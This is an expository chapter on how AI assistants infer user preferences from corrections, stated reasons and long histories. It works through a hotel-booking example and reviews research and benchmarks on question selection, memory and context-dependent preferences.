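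The setting in Morris and colleagues' study was favourable, since the attributes were on the screen and the questions came soon after the choices. Parents choosing schools did less well in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, where the correlation between the weights their choices revealed and the importance they assigned to an attribute averaged 0.39 over seven attributes. The two studies' correlations are not directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues compared nine attributes within each person, while the school study compared parents on one attribute at a time. In practical terms, the parents' stated weights would have led to a different school in 16 per cent of 2,828 choices.

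An assistant can allow for such errors by treating a reason as noisy evidence, as in the calculation that gave E a probability of 0.94. That result depends less on the 0.9 chance that Ana names the true explanation than on the 0.05 chance that she names a false one. An early flight is such a natural excuse for an airport hotel that she might mention it half the time even if A or G were true. Mentioning it would then raise the probability of E only to 0.62. If she would mention it equally often under every explanation, the probability would stay at 0.47. A less obvious reason, such as a liking for watching planes, would be stronger evidence because few people would invent it.

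An instruction avoids much of the difficulty. If Ana says "book the airport hotel whenever I fly early", the assistant can follow that rule whether G, A or E is true. She may be wrong about why she changed her last booking, but she is entitled to decide the next one. The assistant should not take the rule as proof of E, and if she keeps overriding bookings made under the rule, it no longer matches what she wants.

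### Too broad or too narrow

The assistant also has to store what the correction said. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a person's comment they keep, from the full text to a single number. If the assistant records only that Ana preferred one hotel to the other, it loses her reason for the override.

Even a user's full words can leave it unclear how widely they apply. Suppose E is true and Ana says "I need to be near the airport" when she changes her booking. If the assistant stores this as a general preference, it will book her an airport hotel on holiday too. If it stores the remark as a fact about that one trip, it will go back to favouring gyms, and she will have to repeat the correction in the next city. She will notice the second error quickly because it repeats the problem she corrected. The first appears months later on a different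 sort of trip, and she may not connect it with anything she said.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 instructions that apply only in some situations, such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss, and gave them to Mistral-7B, a small language model. They measured how much better the model followed each instruction where it applied, and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. The requests where an instruction didn't apply included near misses, such as a request for good C++ libraries when the instruction was to answer Python coding questions with only code.

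The C3PO method uses GPT-4 to generate requests inside and just outside the scope of an instruction. The model being trained revises its answers to the requests inside the scope, and DPO trains it to prefer the revised answers. Further training teaches it to reproduce its original answers to the requests just outside the scope and to unrelated requests.

| Method | Improvement where the instruction applies | Change where it doesn't |
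|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model overreached most when it was trained with DPO without examples of where a correction doesn't apply. Every remedy for overreach also made the model less obedient, and with C3PO it obeyed less than with the plain prompt. Much stronger models have appeared since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current assistant overreaches, but the tests show why it needs examples of both where a correction applies and where it doesn't. C3PO gets these examples from GPT-4, relying on its view of what most people would mean. That is probably safe for emojis and bosses, but it can't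 settle whether Ana wants an airport hotel on holiday, which she could make clear by adding "only when I fly early".

### A feature the model lacks

Ana sometimes mentions something the assistant has no data on. Suppose she says she left the central hotel because of the noise, but the database has no column for noise. Peng and colleagues' procedure would lose the remark, because GPT-4 could only mark features on a fixed list. It would also do harm by treating every listed feature as irrelevant, because Ana mentioned none of them. Learning from the override alone would be no better, because the assistant would attribute her choice to the airport.

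In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) analyse a general form of this problem, in which a person judges outcomes by their own set of features and nobody has a complete list of them. Lang and Forré show that a learner can use different features if it can translate them into the person's features by weighted sums, and if the translation also fits what the person believes about each outcome. They say such a model "covers" the person's model.

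Suppose the database lists the number of bars near a hotel and the room's floor number, and noise, as Ana perceives it, equals twice the number of bars minus the floor number. A weight of −1 on noise then equals a weight of −2 on bars and +1 on the floor number, so the assistant can act on her complaint without a column for noise. If the noise came from a wedding party, no combination of bars and floor number would represent it.

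Lang and Forré suggest building the translation from the internal representations of large language models, which contain far more concepts than a hotel database. Their proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it. Until the assistant has a suitable feature, it can keep Ana's sentence with the record of the trip and leave the weights on gyms and airports unchanged. If hotel reviews later provide data on noise, the assistant can go back and use what she said.

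## Choosing a question that separates the explanations

Ana's assistant does not have to wait for a correction. It can ask her something before it books, and some questions would tell it far more than others. A common way to choose between them is *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty, averaged over the answers she might give. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

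$$H = -\sum_e P(e) \log_2 P(e)$$

The sum runs over the explanations, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Ana's 20 work trips left the three explanations, gyms (G), airports (A) and airports only before an early flight (E), at 1/3 each. Their entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The expected gain from a question $q$ with possible answers $a$ is

$$I(q) = H_{before} - \sum_a P(a)\, H_{after}(a)$$

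### What Ana's answers would be worth

Suppose the assistant describes a trip with an early flight, an airport hotel without a gym and a central hotel with one, and asks which hotel she would book. Averaged over the three explanations, the probability that she picks the airport hotel is 0.63. If she does, G has a probability of 0.05 and the other two explanations have 0.47 each, with an entropy of 1.24 bits. If she picks the central hotel, the probability of G rises to 0.82 and the entropy falls to 0.87 bits. The expected entropy after her answer is 1.11 bits, so the question has an expected information gain of 0.48 bits.

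The table gives the same calculation for four questions, with the probability under each explanation that she picks the airport hotel.

| Trip and hotels in the question | G | A | E | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early flight; the usual two hotels | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Early flight; gym at the central hotel instead | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Holiday; the usual two hotels | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
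| Holiday; gym at the central hotel instead | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A question that repeats her usual choice gives no information. Moving the gym before an early flight tests only G. On holiday, the same offer distinguishes A from G but leaves the probability of E at 1/3 whichever hotel she picks. The ranking of the questions changes as the assistant learns. Once an override has reduced the probability of G to 0.05, the early-flight question is worth only 0.12 bits, and the last question in the table is worth 0.20 bits.

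The assistant could also ask for her reason. With the reliability assumed earlier for stated reasons (0.9 for the true one, 0.05 for each of the others), the expected gain is 1.02 bits, more than twice that of the best question about hotels. But if she would blame the early flight half the time even if G or A were true, and otherwise name the true explanation nine times in ten, the gain drops to 0.30 bits, and asking her to choose a hotel becomes the better question.

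### When a question is worth the interruption

A question takes up Ana's time, so the assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to save her more than it costs. If $p$ is the probability that the assistant would book the wrong hotel, $L$ the loss from doing so and $c$ the cost of interrupting her, then a question that settles the booking is worth asking when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose she has an early flight and only the central hotel has a gym. The assistant's best guess is that she would choose the airport hotel, but the probability that she would choose the central one is 0.37. Assume that interrupting her is as bad as losing €3. If the booking is refundable and changing it would take €5 worth of her time, the expected loss from booking without asking is €1.80, so the assistant should book. If the room is non-refundable and a mistake would waste €150, the expected loss is €55, so it should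 ask first.

A mistake in a refundable booking costs little only if Ana notices it in time. If she checks half of her bookings and a mistake she misses costs the full €150, the expected loss is about €28, so the question is worth asking after all.

A less informative question can save more money. Asking which hotel she wants on this trip gives 0.48 bits and saves the whole €55. Asking for her reason gives 1.02 bits but saves only €32, because it lowers the chance of a wrong booking from 0.37 to 0.15 rather than to zero. Asking for her reason is better if the answer also improves enough later bookings.

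For software assistants, this way of reasoning goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In slides for a university design course, Mutlu calls it the foundational framework for systems that act unprompted. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then compared the expected utility of opening the calendar, asking first and doing nothing.

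Suppose that opening the calendar has a utility of 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not. Asking first has a utility of 0.8 if the user wants the calendar and 0.7 if not, and doing nothing has a utility of 0.3 or 0.9 in the same two cases. If the probability that the user wants the calendar is $p$, the expected utilities are $p$ for opening it, $0.7 + 0.1p$ for asking and $0.9 - 0.6p$ for doing nothing. The program should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.78, and open the calendar when it is above 0.78. These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the program needs to be surer before it opens one. Inaction is worse for someone in a hurry, so the program can act at a lower probability.

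Horvitz let users set the thresholds and had LookOut do less when its inferences were uncertain. If it could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Ana's assistant could likewise hold a refundable room at each hotel and let her choose.

### Asking which feature mattered

Researchers working on robots tried a more direct approach to credit assignment. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then added a *feature query*, which asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their model of the answer is

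$$P(\text{names feature } i) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_i |\Delta f_i|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w_j |\Delta f_j|}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $\Delta f_i$ is the difference in that feature between the two options, and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable answer. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs between the options.

Under this model, the assistant can learn from a question about Ana's usual two hotels, even though her choice between them provides no information. Suppose it offers her three possible answers: the gym, being near the airport, and being near the airport before an early flight. With $\beta = 1$, she picks the right answer with probability 0.82, and the question provides 0.72 bits of information.

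In simulations with seven driving features, the learner found the true weights faster from combined questions than from comparisons alone, even when the simulated users made mistakes. Ten people then answered 20 questions of each kind, and the researchers used each person's answers to train two versions of the car, one for each kind of question. In ten new traffic situations, participants chose the version trained with combined questions 74 per cent of the time. Each combined question asked for two answers, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much the car learned per answer. The study was also small, and all its participants were students.

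A pilot study suggested that people also compared the two options more consistently when they had to name a feature. Basu and colleagues think this may be because their program chose pairs that differed in only a few features. Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" helped too. But when the program chose its questions by predicting who would give that answer, it did much worse, which surprised the researchers.

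Feature queries only help if the features have names that people understand. They also miss preferences that depend on circumstances unless the list includes the combination, as the third answer did for Ana. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead asks people how much a feature matters in different situations. Users rated the results higher when they had been asked more of these questions. Participants differed widely on when a robot should keep its distance from people. Six of the 12 shared a general view, and the other six had five different views.

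### When the learner is confidently wrong

Choosing questions by information gain is a form of *active learning*, in which a program selects the data it learns from. A weakness of this method is that once an assistant has discarded every explanation except G, every question has an expected information gain of zero.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in image recognition. If most photographs of water birds show water, a program may learn to recognise the water. It then classifies a water bird on land as a land bird with high confidence, so it doesn't request the label that would correct it. The paper's remedy uses records of each image's source, such as the region or the camera. The program averages its uncertainty over the images from each source and requests labels for images from the source with the highest average.

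On a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours, this method needed 106 labels to reach 70 per cent accuracy on the hardest group of images, compared with 736 when choosing the most uncertain individual images. The advantage shrank when each source contained a mixture of typical and atypical images. These experiments tested images rather than preferences, but Ana's assistant could similarly ask about the kind of trip in her calendar for which its predictions are least certain on average.

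Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested active learning on reward confusion, their name for a reward model learning a spurious feature. They used grid worlds such as the one with the glass of water. Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of the agent's recorded runs. It picks the run whose place in the ranking would give the most information about the reward, then finds that place through comparisons with runs already on the list. If the new run beats the third on the list, it must also beat the fourth and fifth, so a few comparisons produce many preference pairs.

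IMPEC had the highest average return on five of six tasks, but only one of those results was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Choosing individual pairs by information gain did no better than choosing them at random. In a further test with 25 repetitions, the learner failed twice with IMPEC and six times with each of the other two methods (p = 0.08 for IMPEC against random pairs). These results are suggestive evidence for IMPEC at best, and they don't show that information gain is enough on its own.

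Random questions needed 1,500 comparisons to match IMPEC's consistency. The paper describes this as ten times as much data, but it counts only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs. IMPEC also used 150 comparisons to build its ranking, so it needed a fifth as many answers from the user. IMPEC is probably also sensitive to wrong answers, because one mistake in the ranking affects all the pairs derived from it.

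IMPEC can ask only about recorded runs, which is a serious limit if none of them separates the explanations. *CRED* (2026) designs new environments as well as new robot motions, much as Ana's assistant can invent a trip with the gym in the other hotel. Users found its questions easier to answer. Inventing options is harder with text, because a program must write two answers that differ only in the property being tested. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that learning from such interventions is infeasible without that control.

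*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with false confidence by changing the robot's prior. The robot learns from demonstrations and identifies features that the person demonstrated poorly. It then discards what it had inferred about those features, keeps the rest, and chooses questions by information gain. After five questions in simulation, the learned behaviour scored 13 per cent higher than with the ordinary prior. The method depends on identifying the right features, so if Ana's assistant doesn't detect that its evidence about gyms is weak, it will keep its false belief.

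### Acting, asking and staying silent

Language-model assistants have to make the same decisions without a fixed list of explanations. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as assistants on a simulated Android phone. A second model played the user, using a written profile of the user's preferences. The assistant saw only a log of the user's past activity, mixed with irrelevant entries, but could ask questions.

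The benchmark has 42 tasks with explicit instructions, 86 personalised tasks with vague instructions, such as to order lunch, and 64 proactive tasks with no instruction. In the proactive tasks, the assistant sees the time, the place and the state of the phone, and must choose whether to act, propose something or stay silent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 60.4 per cent of all tasks. It completed 44.2 per cent of the personalised tasks, compared with 94.4 per cent of the easier explicit ones. It asked only 0.4 questions per personalised task. Of its 48 failures on these tasks, the researchers attributed 32 to asking too little and 13 to satisfying only some of the user's preferences. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but completed fewer tasks, so asking more doesn't guarantee a better result.

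On proactive tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite fault. Of its 20 failures, 12 were unwanted interventions and four were missed opportunities to help. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stayed silent in 73.7 per cent of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 31.8 per cent of those that called for action. Newer models have appeared since these tests in April 2026, so the rates may be out of date. A general instruction to ask more, or to ask less, would still be a poor remedy, because the models erred in both directions.

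The benchmark does little to penalise interruptions. Its success rate doesn't depend on the number of questions, and its measure of interaction efficiency divides the score by that number only from the second question on. An assistant could therefore ask one question on every task without lowering either score. *π-BENCH* (2026), which tests assistants on longer projects, gives the same credit for working out an unstated requirement as for asking about it. Neither benchmark can show whether an assistant asks only when the answer is worth the user's time.

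### Questions that suggest their own answer

"Was it because of your early flight?" is quicker to answer than an open question, but Ana may say yes because it sounds reasonable. Suppose she would say yes with probability 0.95 if E is true and 0.5 if G or A is true. The question then provides only 0.17 bits of information on average. A yes raises the probability of E from 0.33 to 0.49, while a no lowers it to 0.05, so the assistant learns much more when she says no. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she answers correctly nine times in ten, a yes raises the probability of E to 0.82, and the assistant may stop asking too soon.

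A question can also change what she pays attention to. Merker and colleagues had their robot name the feature it was unsure about and ask people to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, this improved the learned rewards and made the questions easier to answer. But some participants disliked it because they wanted to balance all the features or didn't know how much priority to give the one named. In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, naming it helped at first, but later answers made the results worse because they contained no information about how that feature compared with the others.

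If the assistant asks Ana to think about gyms and then choose a hotel, she may pick the one with the gym even if she would give up the gym to sleep near the airport. Describing both hotels in full and asking which she would book avoids drawing attention to the gym. If the assistant needs to know her reason, it can ask an open question, or list the explanations in random order and include "something else".

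## Assistants that learn habits from long histories

In 1993, Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes at MIT described an agent that stored each meeting invitation a user received, along with the user's response. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the most similar past cases and predicted the same response. To judge similarity, it weighted features such as who had called the meeting by how closely they correlated with the user's past actions. Because the weights came from correlations, the agent could credit the wrong feature, as Ana's assistant can. Users could correct it by responding differently, by telling it not to repeat an action, or by giving it made-up examples. They also set two confidence thresholds, one for making a suggestion and a higher one for acting on its own.

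Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the Calendar Apprentice in 1994. It learned to suggest the length, place, day and time of a meeting from the meetings a user had entered. The user could accept or replace each suggestion, and the program learned new rules overnight from recent meetings. Its accuracy fell around the start of a semester, when timetables changed, and recovered as new meetings came in. For example, a rule that put a weekly meeting on Tuesday afternoons might have depended on a teaching timetable that was not part of the rule.

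### Learning without changing the model

Today's assistants can learn about a user while the language model's weights stay the same. They keep a *memory*, a store of text outside the model, and add relevant parts of it to the model's input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, a benchmark for personal assistants, write this process as two steps:

$$M_i = \text{Update}(M_{i-1}, H_i)$$
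$$a \sim \pi(a \mid \text{Retrieve}(M_i, q_i), o)$$

Here $H_i$ is what has happened since the last task, $M_i$ is the updated memory, $q_i$ is the new request and $o$ is what the assistant can currently observe. The model $\pi$ then chooses an action $a$. In the benchmark, an assistant that uses a memory has no direct access to the full history, so it can't recover anything the update left out.

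Credit assignment can go wrong as soon as the assistant stores an event. If it records Ana's hotel but not her departure time, it can't represent the explanation that she wants to stay near the airport only before an early flight (E). If it suggests a hotel and records the suggestion as her choice, it will later treat its own guess as evidence of her preferences.

The assistant then condenses its records into claims about the user. Suppose the records include departure times, but the summary reads "Ana prefers airport hotels". The 20 work trips left E tied with the explanation that she likes airports (A), yet the summary states only A. It also omits the departure times, which the assistant would need in order to reconsider A after her first holiday. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memories, warns that a summary can omit the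 exact date or identifier a later action needs and still score well on tests of recall.

Summaries can also lead an assistant to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose Ana books the airport hotel on one holiday, which favours A over E by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to one. The memory may then contain the booking, a summary of that week and a line in her profile based on the summary. An assistant that treats these as three separate observations will favour A by 1.8³, or nearly six to one.

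Retrieval can leave out the trips that matter. Suppose Ana has taken two holidays instead, with the usual two hotels on offer, and booked the central one both times. Together with her work trips, these bookings give E a probability of 0.93. But if the assistant retrieves only the five records most similar to the new request, and all five are work trips, the probability of E falls back to one third. An assistant may also retrieve the right claim, with its circumstance attached, and still fail to apply it when it acts.

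### Habits hidden in hundreds of sessions

*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current memory systems handle these difficulties. It includes histories for 114 synthetic users, with 37,152 sessions in total, built from existing collections of dialogues about cooking, banking, technical support and travel. Its 3,328 four-choice questions test whether an assistant can infer a habit and apply it to a new request. The wrong answers include outdated choices, habits extended too far, and suggestions the user never accepted.

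One session rarely reveals a habit. In a cooking example, the assistant offers two ways to cut raw vegetables, and the user leaves the choice open. More than 40 sessions later, the user picks "the second option from the earlier pair", diagonal slivers. An assistant that remembers only the later session can't tell which cut the user chose. The user later accepts cubes in separate patches for a shared platter, and half-moons for one packed salad only. When the user asks how to cut vegetables for a new platter, the right answer is cubes, although slivers are the usual habit.

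The travel questions are closer to Ana's case. One user repeatedly favours rooms with both a coffee maker and a fridge, and hotels with a pool, a gym and a hot tub. A new request offers one room with only the coffee maker and another with only the fridge. The history doesn't show which the user would give up, so the right answer is to keep both rooms as options until the user confirms. The user's preference for the pool, gym and hot tub still applies, and it determines the choice between two recreation centres in the same request.

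Zhang and colleagues tested eight memory methods with two language models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-5.3-Flash. They also tested simple searches of past sessions and a compressed version of the whole history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen. A-MEM, which keeps notes about the user, had the highest average of the eight memory methods.

| Information given to the model | Food | Finance | Software | Travel | Average |
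|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22.38 | 23.54 | 24.85 | 28.31 | 24.77 |
| A-MEM | 42.70 | 22.44 | 25.74 | 41.38 | 33.06 |
| Compressed history | 48.25 | 20.54 | 21.76 | 33.38 | 30.99 |
| The relevant evidence | 58.25 | 42.91 | 39.26 | 55.54 | 48.99 |
| The habit and the required action | 98.41 | 98.54 | 99.26 | 99.23 | 98.86 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. With GLM, A-MEM again did best of the memory methods, scoring 33.61 per cent, slightly ahead of the 33.21 per cent from a simple search for sessions similar in meaning to the request. On the travel questions, GLM scored 32.46 per cent without a history, 53.54 per cent with that search and 54.62 per cent with the best memory method, Letta.

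The compressed history raised GLM's average to 41.98 per cent, well above the average for every memory method, possibly because it kept more of the circumstances. In a related test with a smaller Qwen model, the compressed history averaged about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the memory methods with comparable records supplied about 100 to 2,900. The methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

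Scores on the finance and software questions stayed close to chance with every memory method. These questions combine two or three habits, and some concern an earlier date. In one, the user requests a record as it should have stood in May 2023 but has since changed both procedures involved, so an assistant that overwrites old preferences can't answer it.

### When the right evidence is supplied

Giving the assistant the relevant sessions roughly separates failures to find the evidence from failures to use it. If finding the evidence were the only problem, the score should have approached 100 per cent. On travel questions, Qwen's score rose from 41.38 per cent with A-MEM to 55.54 per cent with the relevant sessions, so it still answered about 44 per cent incorrectly. The model therefore also had trouble inferring the habit from the evidence or working out what the habit implied.

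People did much better than the model with evidence of this kind. Two reviewers answered 618 of the travel questions from packets of relevant sessions, and could leave a question blank if no option was clearly right. With blanks counted as errors, they matched the intended answer on 83 and 81 per cent of the questions. On 200 food questions, they made one mistake between them. The researchers later revised 79 of the travel questions, so some were evidently ambiguous, but ambiguity explains only part of the model's errors.

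The last row of the table is weaker evidence about inference, because the model was given the required action along with the habit and only had to match that action to one of the four answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not treat the differences between rows as a precise breakdown of errors.

Retrieval was poor as well. In the test with the smaller Qwen model, the first five sessions retrieved included at least one relevant session for 38 to 41 per cent of the questions. On average, they covered only 11 to 14 per cent of the relevant sessions. One relevant session is often not enough, because it may show the habit without the exception, or the user's choice without the options the user chose from.

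Neither of the two main models was from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the strongest current assistants may do better. Model size alone did not solve the problem. With A-MEM, the average rose only from 29.41 per cent for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to 33.06 per cent for one with 235 billion, and the larger model also had slightly different instructions.

### Passing states and lasting traits

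*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBA-Bench, which tests whether assistants notice when a temporary state should override a lasting preference. In the paper's example, a user who loves spicy food asks an assistant to order dinner just after having a wisdom tooth removed. The assistant can recall the extraction when asked, but may still order a spicy meal because the dinner request doesn't mention teeth. The opposite mistake is to store "eats soft food" as a lasting preference and keep ordering soup long after the wound has healed.

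The benchmark has 6,962 tasks, based on 400 invented people with stable traits, temporary states and changing roles. Only about one turn in 100 of a person's history is relevant to the tasks. In each task, the assistant must write something or fill in the details of an action, such as a booking. Language models then judge how many of the user's unstated requirements the assistant has met. A score of 70 means that it met about 70 per cent of the requirements per task, not that it completed 70 per cent of the tasks.

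The best ordinary model, GPT-5-mini, scored 70.1 using a search of the history. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9, and 81.9 when run in the researchers' own system, IBA-Agent. IBA-Agent searches the history several times for the user's style, preferred structure, trade-offs, corrections and repeated choices, then turns the results into requirements for the task before acting. Without the more thorough search, its score fell by 8.3 points.

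All the models did better on stable preferences than on changing ones. They also answered questions about a preference more accurately than they acted on it. In one case, IBA-Agent and the ordinary model both wrote a diet plan with three meals a day after the user had switched to four. IBA-Agent's five kinds of search cover styles, structures, trade-offs, corrections and habits, so they may help little with an event such as a tooth extraction. An assistant could add a search for recent events that might affect the task.

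### Preferences tied to a context

Some preferences conflict only if the assistant ignores the context in which each applies. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who favours classical methods when writing with Dr Chen and computational ones when writing with Dr Park. The paper's benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. The user states the context at the start of each conversation but reveals the preference only gradually, through feedback on the assistant's answers.

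Kim and colleagues asked ten models to infer the preference behind the new request. They measured *recall*, the share of the true preference that the model identified, and *precision*, the share of its answer that belonged to the true preference. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a recall of 64.6 per cent and a precision of 49.1 per cent. When it received only the conversations with the relevant preference, recall rose to 84.5 per cent and precision to 69.6 per cent. Much of the difficulty was therefore in picking the right context. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86 per cent used preferences from a different context.

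Most models did best when the user had changed their mind, which surprised the researchers. They found that models tended to rely on the latest conversations, which in these histories usually contained the current preference. A model that simply trusted the latest conversations would therefore appear to follow changes in preference. But it could misjudge what Ana wants on holiday if she had taken several work trips just before.

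Summarising each conversation first helped weak models but slightly lowered the scores of some strong ones. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, gained 13 points on the combined measure of precision and recall. Most of the improvement was in recall, so the summaries helped models extract preferences but did little to help them choose the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in *VitaBench 2.0*. Replacing the full history with a memory that the model edited itself raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score from 14.0 to 23.1 per cent but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.6 to 42.7.

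The models rarely had trouble following a preference that Kim and colleagues stated outright. Nine of the ten scored between 8.7 and 9.7 out of 10 for satisfying it. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that models don't act on preferences they have learned. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues placed the relevant preference next to the request, whereas in IBA-Bench the model had to recognise that something in the history was relevant.

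### Storing the evidence with the claim

One remedy is to store each claim with the information needed to judge it. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, use records with four fields. After Ana says "only when I fly early", a record about her might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wants a hotel near the airport |
| Evidence | Changed her booking; explained why the same day |
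| Scope | Nights before an early flight |
| Status | Active |

The status can also be *superseded*, if a newer preference has replaced the old one, or *retracted*, if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. Keeping a retracted record lets the assistant recognise and avoid suggestions based on the old preference, even when they are worded differently. The evidence field refers to events already in the history, so it should not count as new evidence.

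A small language model, which Lu and colleagues call the writer, reads the history and the current request and produces only the records relevant to that request. A larger model then answers or acts. The writer starts again from the original history whenever the history or the request changes, so mistakes in one summary do not carry over into later ones. Rereading the history takes more computing, and a long history may not fit into the writer's input.

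Lu and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, and on 771 tasks from *VitaBench 2.0*, such as ordering a delivery or booking travel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average task score out of 100 with two larger models. "Plain text" is a version of HabitusMem trained without the evidence, scope and status fields.

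| Memory | Questions, Qwen | Questions, DeepSeek | Tasks, Qwen | Tasks, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Best rival memory system | 48.9 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| Plain text | 52.4 | 46.5 | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7 | 48.4 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Full history | 56.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 31.2 |

HabitusMem beat the rival systems, but the extra fields account for only a small part of its lead. They added 1.3 and 1.9 points on the questions, and their gain on the tasks with DeepSeek was not statistically significant. Training the writer to use the request mattered much more. Without the request, accuracy on the questions fell to 40.0 per cent with Qwen and 33.9 with DeepSeek. A version trained only to write records directly from the history and the request scored slightly higher than the full system on the questions, at 55.3 and 48.7 per cent, but lower on the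 tasks.

Lu and colleagues also wrote 90 short tests of the fields themselves. In ten of them, the user had a preference that applied only when a partner was present, then asked for something to do alone. Ana's preference for the airport before early flights is limited in the same way. The writer recorded the limit all ten times. Qwen respected it in all ten tests, compared with seven when it had plain text, but DeepSeek respected it in only two. When the user had withdrawn a preference, the writer marked the retraction every time, but despite these correct records, Qwen answered correctly only once and DeepSeek twice.

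The writer's training could also encourage it to state scopes too broadly. In the examples that taught it to find the preference behind a request, the researchers inserted a record of that preference at the top and gave its scope as "always" every time. The small tests suggest that the writer can still record a limit the user states clearly. They are weaker evidence that it can record a limit it has to infer from behaviour, as it would with Ana's bookings.

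Ten further tests checked whether buying a gift for someone else affected what the assistant thought the user liked. In one, the user says she has got into jasmine tea and then buys some for her sister. When she asks for something for herself, the answer key counts jasmine tea as wrong, even though she has said she likes it. So the models' near-total failure on these tests reveals little about whether they confuse gifts with personal tastes.

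### Stored preferences used too widely

A stored preference can also interfere with unrelated requests. On PersonaMem-v2's general knowledge questions, Qwen answered 64.4 per cent correctly with no memory, 51.9 per cent with the user's full history, and 64.9 per cent with HabitusMem, which passes on only the records selected as relevant. DeepSeek, however, did better on the same questions with the full history than without it.

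The damage can be harder to notice when the assistant acts. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set a tool's default options. If Ana's assistant searches only for hotels near the airport, she may never learn that a central hotel had a room. Her bookings will then seem to confirm the stored preference because she was shown only airport hotels.

To avoid this, the assistant can use an uncertain preference to order the list of hotels rather than remove any from it. It should also record which options Ana saw and who proposed the one she took. Ding and colleagues suggest tracking where each stored item came from, where it applies, and what permits it to influence an action. A guess from past bookings could then change the order of a list, while only an instruction from Ana could limit the search. If the scope of a preference is still unclear, the assistant can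 ask her when a mistake would be worse than the interruption.

None of the benchmarks measures how often assistants overreach in this way. HABIT-Bench includes habits extended too far among its wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues caution that their measures do not give an overall rate of false personalisation. An assistant that scores 33 per cent might mostly overextend habits or mostly miss them.

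### Simulated users and real ones

The users in all these benchmarks are invented, so the researchers know the true preference and its scope, and can add an exception or a change of mind wherever they need one. Inventing users also protects people's privacy. But it makes several parts of credit assignment easier than they would be with a real person.

In CUPID, each conversation has exactly one relevant circumstance, and the user names it in the opening request. An assistant could therefore do well on CUPID without working out which of several simultaneous circumstances mattered. Ana's work trips, by contrast, combine an early flight, a meeting and an employer who pays for the room, and she doesn't have to mention any of them. HABIT-Bench is less explicit than CUPID, but its histories are designed to support one answer, whereas a real history may support several equally well.

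Invented users may also be too consistent. A language model playing a person with a given preference has that preference in its instructions, so its feedback consistently reflects it. Real people forget, compromise, and leave mistakes uncorrected. Human reviewers checked parts of the data and gave CUPID's requests an average realism rating of 4.08 out of 5. Such checks can show that a single request is plausible, but not that people's habits form and change as they do in the generated histories.

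There is evidence from real users, but it is about different questions. The PRISM collection, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers and information about the raters, but each person held only a few conversations. The Calendar Apprentice came closer to a test of long-term learning, with about five user-years of real scheduling. Its accuracy dropped at the start of a semester because of changes that occurred naturally. But it had only a few users, all with academic timetables, and it suggested an answer before the user chose one, so a user who accepted a suggested time may have preferred it or may just not have minded.
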